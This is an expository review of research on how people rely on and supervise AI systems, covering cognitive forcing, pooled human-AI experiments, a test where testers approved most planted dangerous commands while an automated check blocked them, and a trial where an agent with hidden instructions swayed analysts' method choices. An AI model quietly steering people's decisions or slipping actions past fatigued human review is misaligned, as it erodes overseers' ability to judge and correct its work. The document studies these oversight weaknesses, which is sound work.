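Another approach is to make people think before they can accept a recommendation. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where checklists and pauses serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested it with 199 people, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal and replace it with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

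Some participants immediately saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. Others had to do one of three things before seeing it: make their own decision, which they could then revise; wait 30 seconds; or click a button to ask for it. These three requirements did not differ significantly in their effects, so the main results combine them.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, while those who faced some friction followed it 48 percent of the time. Friction raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent. But people with no AI help found it 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so friction undid less than half of the harm. On the stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 percent, which was not a significant change.

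Friction did not make people more accurate overall. They found the right ingredient for 57 percent of meals with friction and 56 percent without it. Since they improved on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, they must have done about five percentage points worse on the rest. Friction therefore seems to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad.

Friction also made the system less pleasant to use. Participants rated the versions with friction as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Average ratings of trust and preference were slightly lower with friction, but the differences were not significant for the whole group.

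The benefits were significant, and largest, among people with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their overreliance fell from 77 to 57 percent, while the fall from 50 to 37 percent among the others was not significant. The others found the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong, but they did not make significantly better decisions on the stricter measure. Enforced reflection may therefore be least helpful to people who are least inclined to check the AI's advice.

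Making people decide first works for a question about a meal, but no one can migrate 214 files by hand just to check the agent's version. A user could still make a small prediction before opening the report, such as how many German customers should have invoices in dollars. If the user expects none and the report lists thirty, the user will easily notice the discrepancy. This would take a minute, but the experiment with meals does not show whether busy users would do it or pick a question that exposes the error.

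### Pooled results

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

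Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

They illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. For fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 percent accurate, people were 55 percent accurate, and the two together were 69 percent accurate. For pictures of birds, the AI was again 73 percent accurate, but people were 81 percent accurate, and the two together were 90 percent accurate.

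Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later used AI agents to collect and analyze 420 papers about generative AI and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so some errors may remain. But the similarity between the two analyses suggests that more capable AI has not been enough for people to learn when to overrule it.

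Unlike the earlier analysis, the newer one found that people gained more from AI help when it came with an explanation. Explanations may have improved, but blind acceptance of the AI's advice would produce the same result. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often will raise their score above what they could achieve alone. Vaccaro and colleagues report the association with explanations only for gains over people working alone, and they caution that it does not establish a cause.

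They also found better results when people and AI divided the work, including in comparisons with the better of the two working alone. This gives some support for letting the agent convert the dates while the user decides the currencies, although experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

### Why the results conflict

The main experiments on explanations differed in ways that explain much of their disagreement.

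| Experiment | People's ability to do the task alone | Effect of the explanation on checking | Pay for correct answers | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | About as good as the AI | Little help | Yes | Mostly increased it |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes | Good, but with much effort | Made it much easier | In one study | Reduced it |
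| Kim and colleagues | Poor | Little help | No | Increased it |

In the maze experiments, people who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got larger, but the highlighted path also helped most in larger mazes. Harder tasks therefore make people depend more on the AI, and a good explanation can offset this if it makes the answer quicker to check.

Payment and stakes affect whether people check. Participants who receive a flat fee for a 15-minute study lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer, so they may check less than an accountant who is responsible for the invoices. But unlike the participants, the accountant also has other work to do, so overreliance at work could be higher or lower than in these experiments.

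Whether a user is wrong to follow an AI depends on how accurate the AI is. Fok and Weld object that the usual definition of overreliance, following an AI when it is wrong, judges people by luck. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI 99.999 percent, it is sensible to follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, given what the person knew. By that standard, some of the overreliance in experiments where the AI is wrong half the time may be a reasonable habit carried over from more accurate systems.

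Studies also disagree because some measure what people report and others measure what they do. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations and sources each made people more confident and more satisfied with the AI's answers, but people accepted more wrong answers with explanations and fewer with sources. A satisfaction survey would not have shown this difference. Results for reported confidence also vary. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI help made people slightly more confident, but found no evidence that explanations increased their confidence further.

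The same problem arises with agents. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 20 professionals using an agent for data analysis, stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. A company comparing two report formats should therefore plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many of them users accept with each format.

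## Experiments in which people supervise AI agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a large test of permission prompts using planted errors. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each command before it runs, or an automated check called auto mode can review commands instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often people and auto mode stopped the same dangerous commands.

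### Catching a dangerous command

A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

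The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
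| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers blocked about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 percent of those it let through. They tended to miss the same commands as the check, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others, so they added little as a second safeguard.

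Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with the length of the session. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue does not explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. If these figures apply elsewhere, sending fewer prompts will not by itself stop users from approving most dangerous commands.

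The decline itself is a little uncertain because Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so the people who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

A block rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because someone who rejects every command will block all the dangerous ones. In ordinary use, people reject about 3 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at a similar rate, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones after 50 prompts. The automated check's 89 percent block rate is hard to interpret for the same reason, since Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions.

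The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers may have been less careful because none of their own files were at risk, or more careful because they knew somebody was evaluating them. A developer about to delete a customer database might read the prompt more closely than the testers did, or might be in more of a hurry.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command. That is enough to estimate the average catch rate fairly precisely, at between 12 and 16 percent, but it reveals little about how testers differ. The average would be about the same if every tester caught one dangerous command in seven or if a seventh of the testers caught all of them and the rest caught none. The difference matters to a company because in the second case it could find the careful people and give them the important approvals.

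Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the test in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for most of its individual and team subscribers, and it promotes the mode as a way to let agents work longer without interruption. The comparison probably favors the check, because Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a clearly dangerous command is likely to be one of these. But the check would still have done much better than the testers if it had blocked only half the commands, and the testers' poor result does not depend on how well the check did.

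The experiment did not test better prompts, such as the kind *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends. People might catch more problems with a prompt like "This will permanently delete 40,000 customer records" than with a line of code. So the result is evidence about current permission prompts, but it doesn't establish how well people could do with better ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, though it did not test whether they review more carefully when the stakes are high.

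### Choosing between two defensible methods

The correct response to the dangerous commands was to block them, but much of the work people give to agents involves choices on which competent people disagree. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial that tested whether experts make such choices themselves when an agent has a preference.

The participants were 50 analysts who worked in causal inference, which means estimating what effect something had, often without data from an experiment. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. They had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory program that some of its members had joined. The cooperative's board wanted to expand the program if it raised productivity by about 3 or 4 percent, but had not defined productivity.

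That left the analysts with four decisions about method before they reached the recommendation. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for that option. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or conceal unfavorable results, and it could abandon the option if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the instructions or the coin flips.

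Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and the follow rates come from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial:

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
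| Method of comparison | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not, or productivity levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that joined, or the full membership | 81% |

Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50 percent, because the coin would have matched the analysts' choice half the time, whatever they preferred.

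Herdağdelen and colleagues also calculated how much the coin changed the analysts' choices. Call the two options A and B. The flip rate is the share of analysts who chose A when the agent favored A, minus the share who chose A when it favored B. With a fair coin, it is related to the follow rate as follows:

follow rate = (1 + flip rate) / 2

A follow rate of 86 percent therefore corresponds to a flip rate of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option merely to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined the analyst's choice in about 72 percent of decisions.

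One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one hears. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that the agent stated its opinion before the analyst did in 77 percent of decisions, and that many analysts probably had not yet formed one. In 39 percent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

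But the agent also changed the minds of analysts who had already stated a preference. Across 38 such cases, analysts switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. Each percentage is based on only about 20 cases, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code for it, then argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

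### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Of the analysts, 52 percent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

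A manager who read these answers could not have told which decisions the agent had settled. The analysts were not necessarily hiding the agent's role or unaware of it. The questions asked for reasons, and a person who finds an argument convincing will normally give the argument rather than say where it came from.

The analysts' confidence also would not have helped the manager identify those who had followed the agent on all four decisions. Their confidence in the recommendation averaged 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 73 for the other analysts.

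### The final recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favored expanding the program or discontinuing it. Of the analysts whose agent favored expansion, 54 percent recommended it, compared with 36 percent of those whose agent favored discontinuing the program. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

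This result does not show that the analysts made up their own minds about the recommendation. With only 50 people, an estimate of 17 points is compatible with anything from no effect to a shift of about 35 points. The analysts also had less left to decide by this stage, because their estimate of the program's effect largely determined the recommendation. Each choice of method could move that estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 or 4 percent.

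The agent could therefore influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an analysis that was not part of the registered plan, the options chosen by coin flip for the four method decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always predicting the more common recommendation. This is weaker evidence than the follow rate, because researchers can try many such analyses and report the most striking, but it fits the way the estimate was built up.

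### Deference without a wrong answer

Overreliance in the usual sense requires a right answer, and the cooperative's choices of method had no right answer. An analyst who measured yield per hectare because the agent suggested it did not make an error. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore call this behavior deference, meaning that the analyst let the agent's view settle a question the analyst was supposed to decide.

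Deference may be reasonable here. The agent gave honest arguments, and people who hear a good argument for one option and none for the other have some reason to choose the first. The trial's results do not show which analysts found the argument convincing and which simply went along with it. The trial also had no group with a human adviser, so a confident colleague might have influenced the analysts just as much.

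Even if both definitions of productivity are defensible, it matters to the cooperative who chooses between them, because the board could expand or close its program based on a coin flip. The board presumably hired an analyst to think about which definition suited its members, and a signature on the report would suggest that somebody had done so.

An agent's influence also matters when many people use the same agent. In a check without participants, an agent with no assigned preference picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Suppose 100 analysts at different companies would have split evenly between two methods, but each uses an agent that favors the same one as persuasively as the agent in the trial. About 86 would choose that method. Their agreement would look like strong evidence for it, although most of the agreement would have come from one model. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026),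 a Chinese report, describes the researchers' similar warning that such a false consensus could also weaken AI safety reviews.

An ordinary agent may have less influence than this, since nobody tells it to argue for its preference as strongly as it honestly can. The 91 percent figure measures how consistent the agent's choices are, not how hard the agent would press them on a user.

### Sample size, registration and analysts who worked alone

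The sample of fifty people is small but large enough to support the main result. The participants made about 200 method decisions in total, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the flip rate runs from 60 to 83 percentage points, well above zero. The sample is less adequate for comparing kinds of analyst. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a moderate difference.

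The participants had passed a test of causal inference, but they were new to the subject of farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience as analysts. People who know a subject well may have firmer views. An accountant who has worked with the same customers for ten years, for example, might be harder to persuade about how to organize those customers' accounts.

Researchers register an analysis plan in advance so that they cannot choose their measures after seeing which ones give interesting results. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs only after the first 17 participants had begun, which leaves some doubt, especially about the less obvious measures. But late registration cannot explain how often participants followed the agent, which was 86 percent of the time overall. Even if the first 17 had followed it on every decision, the other 33 would still have needed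 to follow it about 79 percent of the time to produce that figure.

Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without the agent. Blinded reviewers found serious errors of method or code in 6 of their 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. A gap in errors this large would rarely arise by chance, but because the analysts chose their own group, it may partly reflect other differences between them, such as how they program or how much effort they put into a paid study. With only 11 people, the true error rate for analysts who avoid the agent could be anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths.

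The estimate of deference does not depend on those 11 analysts, because the coin flip provides its own baseline. But they matter for deciding what to do about deference. If the agent prevents many errors, telling analysts to work without it would restore their independence but lead to more faulty analyses. To measure that trade-off properly, researchers would need to randomly assign analysts to work with or without an agent.

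Anthropic employs two of the three researchers and funds the third's fellowship program, so it was again studying its own product. Biased presentation is less of a concern here than in the test of permission prompts, because the main finding is unflattering to the company. The comparison with the 11 analysts, which favors the product, is the weakest part of the evidence.

### Reviewing and editing a plan

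Asking people to review a plan lets them object before the agent has done hours of work. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), with 248 people and an agent that did simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people could easily trust a plan that looked plausible but was wrong.

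Editing a plan can also give people more control without necessarily improving the result. For *Cocoa*, Kevin Feng and colleagues built a system in which a researcher and an agent write a plan together, decide who does each step and revise the plan as they work. Sixteen researchers who tried it in a laboratory found that it made the agent easier to steer than a chat interface did, and was no harder to use. Steering an agent helps only if the user knows what it should do, so this result doesn't show how often people would catch a bad step.

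Expertise seems to make a difference. Ma and colleagues gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists 30 minutes with a coding agent to build a model that predicted which employees would leave. A large software company had used the task in hiring. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions stated this explicitly.

When no one intervened, the agent tended to invent a substitute for the missing information and then predict that substitute from the same data it had used to invent it. For example, an agent might label employees with few meetings as likely to leave, and then find that having few meetings predicts leaving. The resulting model's measured accuracy is 90 percent or more, but the figure is meaningless. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

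Experts more often divided the problem into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and reviewed its work critically. Novices more often left the important decisions to the agent and checked its work only superficially. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work. Those who stayed involved understood their analysis better but completed less of it.

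The flaw should have been visible in a plan. One step would create a label from the number of meetings, and the next would predict that label from the same number. This would probably alarm a data scientist, but a designer might approve it because each step sounds reasonable. Plan review is therefore a much better safeguard when the reviewer could have written a decent plan themselves.

In this study, participants who trusted the agent more reported greater confidence and satisfaction and lower cognitive load, but independent ratings of their work were no higher.

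Ma and colleagues present these results as hypotheses because the study had 20 participants and no random assignment. The time limit also forced participants to choose between finishing and understanding, while job applicants had several days for the same task. People with more time might manage both. Participants also had to think aloud as they worked, which may have made some of them more careful than usual.

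### Agents that ask people for help

An agent can run a task and ask a person for help with particular parts, instead of having the person direct the work and check all of it. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that treats a person as one of the resources it can call on. It divides a task into steps and asks the person when a step needs their preferences, knowledge or authority. A questionnaire before the study gave it a profile of what each person could contribute.

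The researchers compared this agent with a system in which the person led the work and called on the AI as needed. Both systems used GPT-4o, the same tools and the same time limits. Sixteen people planned trips and another 16 wrote story outlines. Each person did two similar tasks, one with each system, and the researchers varied the order.

| | Agent asks for help | Person leads |
|---|---|---|
| Trip plans: requirements met | 86.7% | 72.7% |
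| Story outlines: quality score out of 100 | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Story outlines: reported mental effort | 70.6 | 87.9 |

A program checked the trip plans against requirements such as the budget, valid flight numbers and not repeating restaurants. Another AI model scored the story outlines, but human raters also preferred those written with the agent that asked for help. All the differences in the table were statistically significant. People reported somewhat less mental effort when planning trips with the agent that asked for help, but that difference was not significant.

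The agent mostly asked questions when there was a real decision to make, such as a choice between cost and comfort, and seldom asked for routine confirmation. This supports the idea that a few well-chosen questions can improve the work while demanding less of the user. But the questions may not have caused the improvement, because the agent also took over the planning and led people through the task step by step, and several participants credited that guidance. A fairer test of the questions would compare two agents that both lead the work, only one of which asks for help.

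The evidence has other limits too. The tasks lasted 15 minutes, and all the participants were between 21 and 35. Tang and colleagues say they report only significant results and focus on performance, time and workload, so the published comparison may omit measures on which their agent was no better. GPT-4o is now old, and a newer agent might need less help with a trip or ask better questions.

Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent's guidance. Similarly, the analysts in the judgment-calls trial did less work and saw the result as mostly their own. An agent that asks about cost and comfort leaves that decision to the user, but its choice of question determines which options the user considers. Tang and colleagues suggest adding brief checkpoints to give users more control, but did not test them.

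### Noticing errors and forming a view

The permission-prompt test measured whether people notice an error, while the judgment-calls trial measured whether they form a view of their own. A person can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, an analyst might catch every mistake in the agent's code but still use whichever measure of productivity the agent recommends, while another analyst with firm opinions about method might approve a command that deletes the data.

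Their results therefore cannot be compared on one scale. In the permission-prompt test, a person who never reads the prompts scores 0 percent, and each dangerous command they catch raises the score. In the judgment-calls trial, an analyst whom the agent does not influence still agrees with it about half the time, so a follow rate of 50 percent suggests independence. A rate of 0 percent would mean that the analyst always chose the opposite of what the agent said.

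Attention also played a different part in each. The testers could have protected themselves by reading one line properly, but most evidently did not. The analysts spent an hour on the problem, discussed it with the agent and could explain their choices afterwards. Asking them to concentrate harder would probably not have helped, because they had already thought about the arguments they heard, and most of those arguments were for one side. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore propose that agents present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first.

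Automated checks can take over much of the work of catching dangerous commands, because people broadly agree on which commands should be stopped. They cannot replace a person's judgment calls in the same way, because a second model's choice is only another preference, and it may well match the first model's if both come from the same developer.

The invoicing job could involve both kinds of problem. The blank currencies are an error, so a company could plant similar ones and count how many users catch them. But the agent might also have to decide whether five branches of the same firm should have one customer account or five. Either arrangement could be sensible, so there is no error to plant. To find out whether the users or the agent is making that decision, the company could have the agent favor one account for half its users and separate accounts for the other half, then compare what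 the two groups choose.

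## How people supervise agents in daily use

People who use agents at work have their own files and deadlines at stake. Companies that develop agents have usage records covering millions of these sessions, and most of the published records come from Anthropic. These records can show how often people step in, but not how often they should have, because nobody knows how many errors an ordinary session contained.

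### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without asking first more often than newer users did, and also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

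Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The other possible reading is that users are growing complacent and interrupt more for some other reason, perhaps because they are giving the agent harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic also mentions.

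The interruption rate can rise while users catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 6 of a new user's first 100 turns, and the user stops it in 5 of them. A year later, the user gives it harder work. It now goes wrong in 20 out of 100 turns, and the user stops it in 9 of them. The interruption rate has risen from 5 to 9 percent, as in Anthropic's data, but the user now lets 11 bad turns through instead of 1.

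Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users correct the agent or give it missing context in only about 3 percent of turns.

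Part of the increase may come from users objecting in a different way. A user who approves each action can object by rejecting a prompt, while a user with auto-approval has to interrupt. If we assume four prompts in each turn without auto-approval, a rejection rate of 3 percent per prompt means that users reject at least one prompt in about 11 percent of those turns. If new users approve manually in 80 percent of turns and experienced users in 60 percent, adding rejections to interruptions gives about 14 objections per 100 turns for new users and 16 for experienced ones. Interruptions can therefore nearly double while users object about as often as before.

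The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have switched to auto-approval because they never liked that setting.

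To separate the two readings, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, and measure what share of the agent's serious errors they stop. If that share holds steady or rises, the users have probably found a better way to supervise, whereas a falling share probably means they have become complacent. Reviewers would need to look for errors in a random sample of finished sessions, including ones that nobody interrupted. Records of which files users opened and how soon after an error they stepped in would also help.

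The study's only evidence about results comes from inside the company. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Evidently, people can intervene less without getting worse work. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so it may have counted some tasks with unnoticed errors as successes.

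Most of the work people supervised in these records was short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even at the peak in January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. The five-hour invoicing job would have been extremely unusual. Records of Claude's use through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, suggest that people may be less involved in harder work. Claude found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

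Agents also start some supervision themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it did so most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and less often to get approval for an action (11 percent). Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

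### Prompts, plans and flagged sessions

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans. It attributes the difference to people examining plans more carefully and often approving prompts by reflex.

That may be true, but the same figures could come from users who read everything. A prompt concerns one action, whereas a plan contains many choices, any of which may be unacceptable. If a user objects to 3 percent of individual choices, the probability of objecting to at least one in a plan with 16 choices is

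1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

So a user who was equally careful with permission prompts and plans would reject 3 percent of the prompts and 39 percent of such plans. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent has not carried it out yet, and the user may only want a small revision. To compare how carefully people check each, an experiment could randomly assign users to see the same questionable choice, such as entering blank currencies as dollars, in either a plan or a permission prompt. The controlled test with 1,053 testers is better evidence that people overlook dangerous prompts, though it did not test plans.

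The approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. People who still see many prompts may therefore be more careful than average, because those most inclined to approve everything may see few. But rules also remove routine prompts, so it is hard to tell whether 97 percent overstates or understates how readily people approve actions.

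The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier approval rate of 93 percent. If that figure measures the same thing as the later 97 percent, the share of prompts that users reject has fallen from 7 to 3 percent. Users may have grown more fatigued, or the agent may be proposing fewer bad actions.

The August report also compares harm under manual approval and under auto mode, Claude Code's automated check. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a live database rated 7, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent with auto mode.

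Auto mode was not yet the default and users chose which mode to work in, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, and dangerous work leads to more serious accidents under any kind of supervision. Cautious people may also have preferred manual approval, which would bias the comparison the other way.

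Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look very different. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them, and the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3 percent of those involve serious harm. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions contain more unusual commands, the figure is 2.4 percent, even though the rate across all sessions is 0.63 percent in both modes.

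Anthropic could have tested this by switching the default for a random half of accounts first and then examining a random sample of all their sessions. The results would also help with the dispute over whether products should remove permission prompts.

### Supervision as a full-time job

Anthropic's employees use agents much more heavily than most people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents employees ran interactively were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organization. The calculation adds together the hours of agents that run at the same time, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes a 40-hour week for each employee. It measures running time, so it does not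 mean that the agents did six times as much useful work.

No one could read everything these agents write. The study converted each department's output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results:

| Department | Hours needed to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
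| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The last figure is more than six million words a week. Much of this may be code or intermediate text that nobody needs to read, so the table does not show how much time people should spend checking. But reading even a tenth of it would take an engineer 42 hours, and judging whether it was right would take longer.

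Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person's input. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agent output.

Hochstein objects that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. Unlike an idle employee, a waiting agent may cost very little. Suppose a user has six hours a day to check work, and each job takes an hour to check properly. Starting twelve jobs instead of six will keep more agents busy in the morning, but by evening six jobs will be waiting for review or will have gone through unchecked.

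A company that tried to reduce the time agents spend waiting could easily make supervision worse, because the quickest way to keep an agent working is to approve whatever it asks. Waiting still matters when it delays something people need. If an invoicing agent asks about blank currency fields at ten and the user answers at two, the job finishes four hours late. It is therefore better to measure how long jobs take and how many errors remain in them than how busy the agents are.

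Some of the waiting may come from poor communication. Hochstein quotes an engineer from the study who compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. If every request looks equally urgent, a user with six agents has to open all six requests to find the one that matters.

Employees responded by devoting a larger share of their agent use to what the study calls meta-work, such as writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building monitoring tools. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive sessions. An automated classifier identified it from a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), an account of a Guardian article, describes the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, but the study measured sessions, which can vary greatly in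 length.

Building tools to supervise agents could save a lot of reading. One example in the study was an agent that sorts requests from other agents. But someone has to check that this agent shows the user the right requests, because one sorting mistake could hide several mistakes by other agents. If it treated the currency question as routine, the user might never see it.

박정환 explains that the study also compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People were equally likely to delete or reverse the two kinds of code later, which is some evidence against a large drop in quality. But people reverse a change only when they notice a problem and trace it to the code. In the invoicing case, someone in accounts corrected a bill by hand, which would leave no mark in the code.

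Anthropic may not be a typical company, and outsiders cannot reproduce the results because the company has not released the data. It also tripled in size within a year, which changed who did what. According to Bot Mutiny, outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the study, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing.

### Evidence from other companies and independent researchers

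The best independent test of complacency among agent users comes from software development, where repositories record how people review each other's changes. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tracked 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as would be expected if they had become complacent.

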